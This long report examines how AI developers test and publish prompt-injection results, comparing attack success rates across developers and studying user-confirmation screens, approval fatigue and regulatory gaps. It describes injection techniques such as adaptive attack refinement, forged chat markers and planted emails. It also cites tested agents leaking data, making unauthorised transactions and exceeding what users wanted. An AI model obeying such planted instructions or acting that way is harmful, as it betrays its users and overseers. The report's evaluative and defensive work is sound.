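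Mathrubhumi also reports that injections "occasionally" got past the guardrails in tests before launch, which could mean one attempt in a thousand or one scenario in three. Muse is therefore the clearest example here of a product that its developer tested but that has no publicly known attack success rate. Meta has promised that its Safety & Preparedness Reports will cover evaluation results and remaining limitations. By that standard, a report on the Muse agent should include the success rate and describe what the simulated or real user did when Muse asked for approval.

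### Google's papers, posts and reports

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's new model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence, which often involve reading text from strangers. Google released it with a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). The report's "Adversarial Robustness" chapter covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, but not prompt injection.

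An injection result could appear under another heading, such as safeguards that operate while the model is in use, or in the separate model card for Argon. The chapter titles alone don't show that VentureBeat's finding about Gemini 3 also applies to Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed Argon but not Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon when its newest entry was from November 5. Its only card named after a computer-use model was from October 2025.

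Google's best-known injection figures come from outside its model cards and concern models it has since replaced. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models when they have access to a user's data. SecurityWeek, a security news site, gives results from this research for one adaptive method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning. The attacker writes several injections, tries them, discards the weak ones and develops the rest, without knowing the model's inner workings. In an email scenario, the method's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), acknowledged that no model is completely immune.

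Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an automated attacker refines a malicious email meant to extract sensitive information. Google then measures how often the email works across many different conversation histories that the attacker has not seen. This rules out attacks tailored to one exchange and makes the test more realistic than one with an empty history. But the user's side of the conversation appears to be fixed in advance, so in the terms used for Gray Swan's arena, the test is single-shot tool use with a scripted history.

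For its products, Google describes its testing and protections more than its results. It runs internal and external programmes to find new attacks on Workspace with Gemini, its office suite. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* explains the protections around the model, which include asking the user to confirm some actions.

In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what a successful injection could do in Google's browser agent, Chrome with Gemini, but not how often injections succeed. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, so a hostile page that embeds your bank's page can't see your balance. The researchers found the preconditions for bypassing this rule through the agent in Chrome, but carried out the full data theft only on ChatGPT Atlas. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot was better protected because its agent had less freedom.

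Outsiders have measured Gemini more recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in every column of Meta's table, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the two lowest attack success rates of the 22 models on PromptArmor's leaderboard, 2.4% and 4.3%. These figures make a large improvement between the two generations likely, but they don't measure it because they come from different tests and attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for Gemini 4 Neon as well. Its headline figures are for jailbreaks and for cheating on tasks, but they are easy to mistake for injection results because the jailbreak scores are also given as the chance of a break within one attempt.

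The competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from Google. This may be one reason why Gray Swan scores for Gemini come from Google's competitors.

### Developers known mainly through an outside test

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) organises its safety tests around malicious use and loss of control, with further assessments of dangerous capabilities. Prompt injection fits awkwardly into this scheme, since the user is not malicious and the model has not escaped anyone's control except by obeying a stranger. A developer could file an injection test under either heading, so the scheme alone doesn't settle whether xAI has one. The card also notes that Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several, and that most tests use the single agent. With several agents, each one's messages become another channel through which a planted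 instruction can travel.

PromptArmor's benchmark includes models from xAI, the US company Reflection, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7. Success rates against the Chinese models ranged from 30.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 50.0%, did clearly worse than the earlier Kimi K3, at 31.4%. The rate for Reflection's Beam 1.0 was 72.9%, higher than for any of the Chinese models.

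For several developers, this is the most current number available, so its limits matter. Every score on the leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 210, which could mean 210 separate cases or 42 cases run five times each. The leaderboard's k=5 label suggests the second reading. If that reading is right, the margins of error are too narrow, because five runs of one case tend to agree. Scores also vary widely between tests. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 38.6% on this one, far above its AgentDojo result and far below its result in realistic coding.

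### What changes when anyone can download the model

An open-weight developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and other people run the model on their own machines. The developer therefore has no single product to test. One deployer may connect the model to a mailbox with no protections, while another only lets it read documents. A result "with safeguards on" has no fixed meaning, because the developer doesn't decide which safeguards deployers use.

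Openness also helps attackers in three ways. They can practise on an exact copy of the model for as long as they like, so Anthropic's argument that each extra attempt risks detection doesn't apply while they practise. They can read the markers that separate the user's words from a tool's output, which makes the markers easier to forge, as in *ChatInject*. And when the developer trains a more robust version, the old copies stay in use until each deployer replaces them.

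Some duties therefore fall on whoever deploys the model, because the developer cannot carry them out. Only the deployer knows which tools the agent has, whose text it reads and what it can send out. The deployer also decides whether a user's answer reaches the model as a user message or as a tool result. In the clarification experiment, attack success rates for some models differed greatly between the two. The deployer can also strip forged markers from incoming text, restrict tools, require approval for payments and test the finished agent through each channel that outsiders can reach.

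Many deployers are small firms that could never hire professional attackers, whereas a developer can test once for everybody, which is a good reason to keep some of the duty with the developer. A developer can attack the bare model in a public reference harness and publish the result with the settings, so that deployers know where they start. Meta's coding benchmark does this with OpenCode in its default configuration, even though Muse Spark 1.1 is available only through Meta's own servers. Meta also plans to release reference configurations that include protections. A result from a reference harness is a starting point at best, because Muse Spark 1.1's score differed widely between two harnesses in the same benchmark.

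A developer can also publish its protections, as Meta did with LlamaFirewall, which accompanies its open Llama models. LlamaFirewall combines a classifier for incoming text with a second model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. VentureBeat reported that the two together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. The lower rate applies only to deployers who install both, and only to the extent that the attacks they face resemble AgentDojo's.

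Closed models raise a milder version of the problem. VentureBeat warned buyers that Anthropic's browser result with safeguards applied to Anthropic's own products, and that customers who use the model through the API don't get the same protections. Microsoft and Amazon build models and also host those of other companies, so a customer who rents a model from them needs to know whether the developer, the host or the customer runs the filters.

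### The ten developers side by side

"Not established" in this table means that the developer may have published an injection result, but this is unconfirmed. The last column gives PromptArmor's figure for each developer's best-scoring model.

| Developer | Its own injection results | Surface | Attack success rate | Does the user take part after the first request? | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
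| Anthropic | Published in system cards | Coding, desktop, browser | Claude Opus 5, per attempt, safeguards off: 0.56%, 0.54% and 3.70% | Not stated; probably not | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5: 10.0% |
| OpenAI | Published in system cards | Simulated tools; dots with simulated email | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% per query. Dots: none in 100 bulk runs | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Google | Published outside the card for Gemini 2.5; products tested, rates not established; Gemini 4 not established | Email | Gemini 2.5: 53.6% with one adaptive method | Scripted history; later replies not stated | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4% |
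| Meta | Published in the model report for Muse Spark 1.1; Muse agent tested, rate not established | Simulated workplaces; coding | Muse Spark 1.1, within five attempts: 2.5% on AgentDojo, 68.2% in realistic coding | Not in AgentDojo; not stated for coding. A simulated user answers in SAVE-Bench, which has no injection rate | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
| xAI | Not established | – | – | – | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
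| Microsoft | Not established | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Not established | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Not established | – | – | – | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 49.5% |
| Moonshot | Not established | – | – | – | Kimi K3: 31.4% |
| Alibaba | Not established | – | – | – | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |

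## How user confirmation is tested as a defence

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have agents that ask the user to approve some risky actions. Asking stops an attack only if the agent does it before acting, the request reveals what is wrong, and the user refuses. Developers have mostly published figures on whether the agent asks. Evidence on what users see and how they answer comes mainly from academic studies and one large experiment by Anthropic.

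### Whether the agent asks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an early measurement of "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions before which the agent asked for approval. The agent, whose model is now several generations old, scored 91.0%, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% scored by two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. OpenAI thought the figure understated the agent's recall because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Among critical actions, recall was 100.0% for payments and document permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

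An agent can get perfect recall by asking for confirmation before every action, and the system card doesn't report how often the agent asked unnecessarily. OpenAI also manually checked eight tasks in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

Both checks concern the agent's own mistakes, and their descriptions mention no attacker. The card also lists confirmations as a defence against prompt injection, but its injection tests covered only the model's behaviour, not the full set of defences, so it doesn't show how often the agent still asked for confirmation after an injection had misled it. An agent that has accepted an injected instruction may judge the risk of an action differently, so recall in ordinary tasks may not carry over to attacks.

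For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured outcomes instead. It tested models in simulated workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with and without a confirmation policy. The policy, which users get by default, is a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get approval. The table shows the percentage of misaligned outcomes, meaning consequences the user did not intend.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
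|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. It helped most with transactions, where it is usually clear when to ask. It did not help Astra with data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go), where the rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. That rise may be noise, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. Still, leaking data is a common aim of injections, and with the policy on, it is now Astra's most frequent failure in the table.

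The difficulty in these tests comes from ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, not from an attacker. So although OpenAI calls the tests "intentionally adversarial", none of these figures is an attack success rate. Every task can be finished safely. OpenAI doesn't say what happens when the agent asks for approval, so the policy may lower the rate partly by making the agent ask more often.

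Dots have their own confirmation policy. OpenAI revised and retested it after the human red-teaming but didn't publish success rates from before or after. In a harder version of the workplace tests, the overall rate of severe misalignment with dots was 0.84%, slightly lower than for the same model in Codex. The dots harness also gave the policy higher priority than Codex did, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's wording.

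The policy also restricts contact with outside agents unless the user has requested it. In the message-board test, Astra had tried to communicate in 27% of runs, but as a dot it never tried. This result is the closest OpenAI comes to showing that a confirmation policy changes how an agent responds to planted text. However, Astra had not followed the board's instructions in either set-up, so the improvement was in avoiding contact rather than resisting attacks.

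### Whether the request tells the user enough

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems with runtime approval and finds that most prompt the user about single commands or calls, while a few ask about a whole plan. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. The alternative was usually an automatic reviewer that users had limited ability to inspect or control.

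*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

To judge a request, the user may also need to know what happened earlier in the task. In the office-move example, a request to send "summary.pdf" to Maria looks harmless, but the user can't judge it without knowing what went into the file. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such context helps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of approval screen, 20 to each, and had each volunteer decide whether to approve six harmless and six unsafe requests.

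| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

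Between the first row and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by about 6, so the fuller screens did not simply make people refuse everything. Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. Organising the same facts better may also have helped, but after adjustment the 95% interval for that difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

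Better screens also take longer to read. The extra 17 seconds per decision would add about 28 minutes a day for someone who gets 100 requests. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the best screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

The best confirmation screen showed facts taken from a separate record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account. This matters in an injection test because the agent itself may be compromised, but it also means the results don't apply to products whose model writes its own approval requests.

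### Whether people refuse

The largest experiment on user confirmation is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post explaining why the company was replacing most approval prompts with an automatic classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

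Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many.

The experiment may understate how careful people are. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and they may have tired sooner than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was defending a change to its product. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were low from the start.

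Anthropic's usage figures are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they clearly read some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they think it is dangerous.

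Many users also skip some or all of the confirmation prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and in June almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Test results for an agent that always asks for confirmation don't apply to these sessions.

The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two tests differed in their tasks, their participants and how often danger appeared. Half of the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real injections are presumably much rarer still, so Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in this respect.

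*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied the related problem of whether people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. The 303 participants each did three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The rate of noticing was 8.6% with a one-time disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

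People noticed a problem only 25.0% of the time, even with alerts that appeared just when something looked wrong, which should be the easiest kind to act on. Technical experts did no better than other users. However, the study measured awareness, not decisions about particular actions, so the 25.0% would not include someone who refused a payment because the amount was wrong but didn't suspect an attack.

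People also miss ordinary errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. When participants missed these defects, they were often very confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people overlooked errors in the usual list of an agent's steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes that work as finding that a redesigned list raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. So asking users whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for testing what they approve.

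### Can ordinary users be expected to spot an injection?

When Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for general office work, in January 2026, its help page advised users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that it was not fair to expect this of people who don't program.

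The objection is persuasive for monitoring. To spot an injection among dozens of file operations and searches, a user has to know what normal operation looks like, and the results from Li and colleagues suggest that even technical knowledge doesn't help much. The objection is less persuasive for a clear request to approve one action. A user who sees a request to send the whole inbox to an unknown address can recognise that they didn't ask for it without knowing what an injection is. How far the objection applies to confirmations therefore depends on what the screen shows and how many requests came before.

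Developers reply that they don't rely on the user alone. The 2025 card for ChatGPT agent lists confirmations as one of six defences against injection, alongside safety training, automated filters, a mode that pauses when the user looks away, limits on network access and the removal of memory. An OpenAI help page also describes confirmations as one of several safeguards. OpenAI's post on Atlas advises users to give narrow instructions and limit the agent's access to logged-in sites, so that less depends on any one approval.

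This is a good answer to the charge that developers leave security to the user, but it doesn't show how much protection the user adds. If people reject dangerous requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, confirmation stops about one in seven of the attacks that reach it. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, it would stop about three in four. The model and the user may also miss the same attacks, because an attack that looks legitimate enough to fool the model may look legitimate to the user too.

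Anthropic has responded by asking users to approve fewer actions. Auto mode returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Claude can also ask the user directly after a block. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users may read requests more carefully if they see fewer of them and most concern actions that a classifier has already found risky, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

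Anthropic has published more about the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, shared the successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen it, and then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's retest of the dots policy, which used scenarios from the original exercise.

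Anthropic also commissioned an injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. The test is more informative about the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

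In Anthropic's earlier tests of automatic review, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the test ends at the question

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attacks on an agent. It never carries out the attacker's goal on its own, but in 50 cases it asks the user to approve a harmful action, and each run ends there. The published attack success rate is 0%. The studies of human approval suggest how many of the 50 requests a person might have approved:

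| Approval rate taken from | Harmful requests approved | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 12 of 50 | 1.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest screen | 28 of 50 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 43 of 50 | 4.3% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they illustrate the uncertainty and don't predict results for any particular product. But they are enough to change a ranking. An agent that never asks and carries out 10 of the 1,000 attacks has a published rate of 1%, which looks worse than the other agent's 0%. Once the user's decisions are counted, it would be the safer of the two in all three rows.

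Ending the run also hides what the agent does after a refusal. It might finish the legitimate task, abandon it or ask again. An answer can also introduce new hostile text, as in the clarification experiments.

Counting every confirmation request as a failure is also a mistake. An agent that flags a strange payment and waits has done something useful, and a user with a clear screen and few interruptions may well refuse the payment. That depends partly on how often the agent also asks about harmless actions. An agent that asks 50 times a day may have perfect confirmation recall and still leave its user in the same state as Anthropic's testers when they caught one dangerous command in twenty.

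## What safety frameworks, codes and laws require developers to disclose

OpenAI could probably follow its own safety framework, and California's law on frontier models, without publishing any prompt-injection results. Developers' frameworks focus on catastrophic harm that a model could do, and the main laws adopted the same focus. Prompt injection is a weakness that outsiders exploit, usually to harm one user or company at a time. These rules cover it only when someone can connect it to a catastrophe, so the injection results in system cards are largely voluntary.

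### What OpenAI promises to publish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework addresses disasters that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It doesn't mention prompt injection or multi-turn tests.

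For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each tracked category, its reasons for releasing the model, and "any other context about a model's development or capabilities that was decisive". If the model is above a High threshold, it also promises to publish information about the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this, for example to protect intellectual property. On this wording, OpenAI would have to publish an injection result only if it was decisive in the decision to release the model or concerned a safeguard against severe harm.

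The GPT-6 Astra card makes the same division. OpenAI covers prompt injection in the robustness chapter, alongside jailbreaks, and reports its framework's assessments in a much later chapter. OpenAI could therefore retire two of its older injection tests in that card without departing from its framework.

### Why injection is not a tracked danger

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The right-hand column below gives this report's judgement, not OpenAI's, of whether the risk from planted emails that make assistants leak data or divert payments meets each one.

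| Criterion | Meaning | Planted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path to severe harm | Only at enormous scale, for example if one message spread among millions of agents |
| Measurable | Tests can track the potential for that harm | Attack success, yes; total damage, much harder |
| Severe | The harm reaches the framework's threshold | Not for an attack on one user or company |
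| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of 2021 | Mostly not, since criminals already stole data and diverted payments by phishing |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Sometimes; a leaked file stays leaked, but a bank may reverse a payment |

The criteria also apply to capabilities, and being easy to hijack isn't a capability. To measure a capability, OpenAI uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools and settings, to find out the most an attacker could get out of it. An injection test needs the model customers receive, with its trained resistance intact, so a capability evaluation can't double as an injection test, even if both involve long tasks with many tool calls.

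There is a reasonable case for leaving injection out, since a policy on catastrophes would lose its focus if it covered every security flaw. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with less severe harms. In the same version of the framework, it dropped persuasion as a category because the risk didn't meet the criteria, and said it would handle political manipulation through usage rules and investigations. But the framework's promises about disclosure don't cover risks that OpenAI handles elsewhere.

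### Hijacked agents, misuse and misalignment

OpenAI plans its safeguards around two main ways severe harm could happen: a malicious user exploits the model, or a misaligned model causes the harm by itself. A hijacked agent fits neither description well, because the attacker is a third party, the user is honest, and the model may be well aligned.

The framework's appendix on misaligned models could cover such cases. It addresses models that cause severe harm autonomously, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary", and prompt injection is one form of subversion. OpenAI's example safeguards include requiring a human to approve an agent's actions and the instruction hierarchy, which it describes elsewhere as research on getting models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions.

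The appendix contains something close to a test of user approvals. When a monitor flags an action, either the system should block it outright or empirical studies should show that users with the relevant expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags" before significant harm occurs. Few developers have published such evidence. Anthropic's paid testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, would fall far short of this standard, although they were answering ordinary permission prompts and not a monitor's warnings. OpenAI offers the test only as an illustration and warns readers not to treat the appendix as a definitive checklist.

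Another of the appendix's examples is a model that follows instructions "even when vague". OpenAI suggests testing this in realistic settings. An agent with a vague instruction will often need to ask a question, but the appendix doesn't specify whether the test should include someone to answer it.

The gap became more important when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. An outsider who hijacks an agent that capable can use its abilities without opening an account. This is the best argument for treating injection resistance as a safeguard against severe harm, at least for models at this level. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the safeguards, covers the same two routes, malicious actors who use the model and misaligned actions by the model. Its robustness figure, a refusal rate of 91.5% compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is for cyber jailbreaks, so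 it concerns malicious users.

Some of Astra's safeguards would work better than others against a hijacking. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, but a hijacked agent works from an honest customer's account. The monitor for misaligned actions looks more useful, because it checks the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop unauthorised activity whoever caused it. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the agent continues, while on other surfaces, such as the API, the task stops. A test run through the API would therefore miss attacks that succeed because a hasty user approves the action.

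OpenAI plans to change the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) calls for an approach that goes beyond the current version and takes more account of the environments in which models operate. Those could include mailboxes and websites, where models read text written by strangers. So far the categories look much the same. The GPT-6.2 card still assesses the three tracked categories, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes protection after release as a matter of "misuse and misalignment at scale".

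### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for periodic Risk Reports, including what Anthropic may redact and how outsiders review them. None of its main headings refers to prompt injection or to tests with users. A Risk Report could still discuss injection as a route to catastrophe, but Anthropic publishes its injection results for coding, desktop and browser agents in system cards.

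Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework also start from dangerous capabilities. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's own five criteria, so the resemblance is partly deliberate. It is unclear whether either Google DeepMind's or Meta's framework requires an injection result. Meta's reports on Muse Spark include injection tests alongside the assessments of catastrophic risk, so a framework's scope need not limit what a developer publishes.

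### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This helps explain why the laws have a similar gap.

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses both this law and the EU code. It covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Like the Preparedness Framework, it doesn't mention prompt injection.

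The threshold for harm is much lower, though. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An injection attack could conceivably meet that threshold. If one hidden instruction reached the users of a popular assistant and cost each victim $5,000, losses would exceed $1 billion with more than 200,000 victims, but a regulator would have to accept that all those thefts were a single incident.

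Prompt injection might also fall under the definition of loss of control. OpenAI's definition includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that obeys an attacker's planted email and empties its user's account has left the user's control and done something very like theft. But it is following the attacker's orders, so its conduct is hardly autonomous. OpenAI also grades this risk by how skilled, independent and deceptive a model is, so a model could be in the lowest tier and still obey every planted email it reads.

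A developer can probably comply with SB 53 without reporting a prompt-injection result, unless it treats injection as part of a catastrophic risk. In that case, the law requires a summary of that risk assessment. The law doesn't specify an attack success rate, an attempt budget or a test in which the user replies.

The duty to report incidents adds little public information about prompt injection. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which involve death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An injection attack that made an agent forward one user's inbox would not qualify. OpenAI's internal response plan defines incidents more broadly and draws on sources such as support tickets and automated monitoring. The company then checks whether the law requires an external report,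 so it could investigate a real injection attack thoroughly without disclosing it to the public.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the law is not due to take effect until January 2027. It too requires a published safety framework and incident reports and focuses on catastrophic harm, so the same conclusion about injection results probably applies.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

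The AI Act is binding. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, the Act requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Trying to jailbreak a model into helping with a biological weapon clearly serves that purpose, but testing whether a prompt injection can make it forward a user's inbox does so only if the developer can link the weakness to a systemic risk.

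OpenAI describes the code's category of harmful manipulation as the distortion of human behaviour, with election interference as one example. That excludes a web page that misleads a browser agent, even though a prompt injection does manipulate the agent.

The Act's cybersecurity duty for these models also has limited relevance to prompt injection, because it concerns the protection of the model and its physical infrastructure. OpenAI says it meets the duty by encrypting the weights of unreleased models, restricting access to them, screening staff and having outsiders try to break in. These measures protect the model from theft and sabotage, but they don't protect a customer whose agent reads a hostile email. A developer could therefore have excellent security in this sense and still score very badly on prompt-injection tests.

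Under a separate cybersecurity duty, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities, a description that fits prompt injection well. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses, so the duty would naturally apply to the CV-scoring system that obeys a candidate's hidden instruction. It usually would not apply to a general email assistant. Even for high-risk systems, the duty requires resilience, and a provider can meet it without publishing an attack success rate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from their original date of August 2026, so buyers will need to check whether the rules apply yet.

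One advantage of the EU rules for interactive agents is that they continue to apply after a model's launch. OpenAI will update its report on a covered model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the systemic risks no longer holds. Its examples include a serious incident and new "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Connecting a model to millions of mailboxes, as OpenAI did with dots, could warrant an update. However, the update would still concern systemic risks, and the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

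A regulator could read these texts more broadly and ask for evidence about prompt injection under the category of loss of control. The texts also don't prevent developers from volunteering that evidence.

### Government guidance and tests on agent hijacking

Governments have dealt with injection more directly in technical guidance than in law. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, calls the problem agent hijacking. Its 2025 guidance mainly recommends continuing to improve the shared test environments, adapting attacks to the model under test, reporting results for each kind of attack as well as on average, and measuring repeated attempts. In CAISI's own experiments, tailoring attacks and repeating attempts both raised success rates considerably.

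Reporting each kind of attack separately is useful because the consequences differ so much. CAISI and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, added attack goals to AgentDojo such as running malicious code, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. An average that combines these with less harmful attacks could improve while the most harmful one still works.

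Like AgentDojo, the guidance does not require tests in which someone answers the agent's questions. A developer could follow all four recommendations and still test only single-shot tool use.

In September 2025, CAISI also reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. All the models compared are now old, but the report shows that a government body can publish an injection result for a developer that hasn't published its own.

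OpenAI lists the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra under alignment and monitorability (how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), not prompt injection.

### Which rules bind, and who checks

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Does it explicitly require an injection result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | OpenAI's safety group, leadership and board | No |
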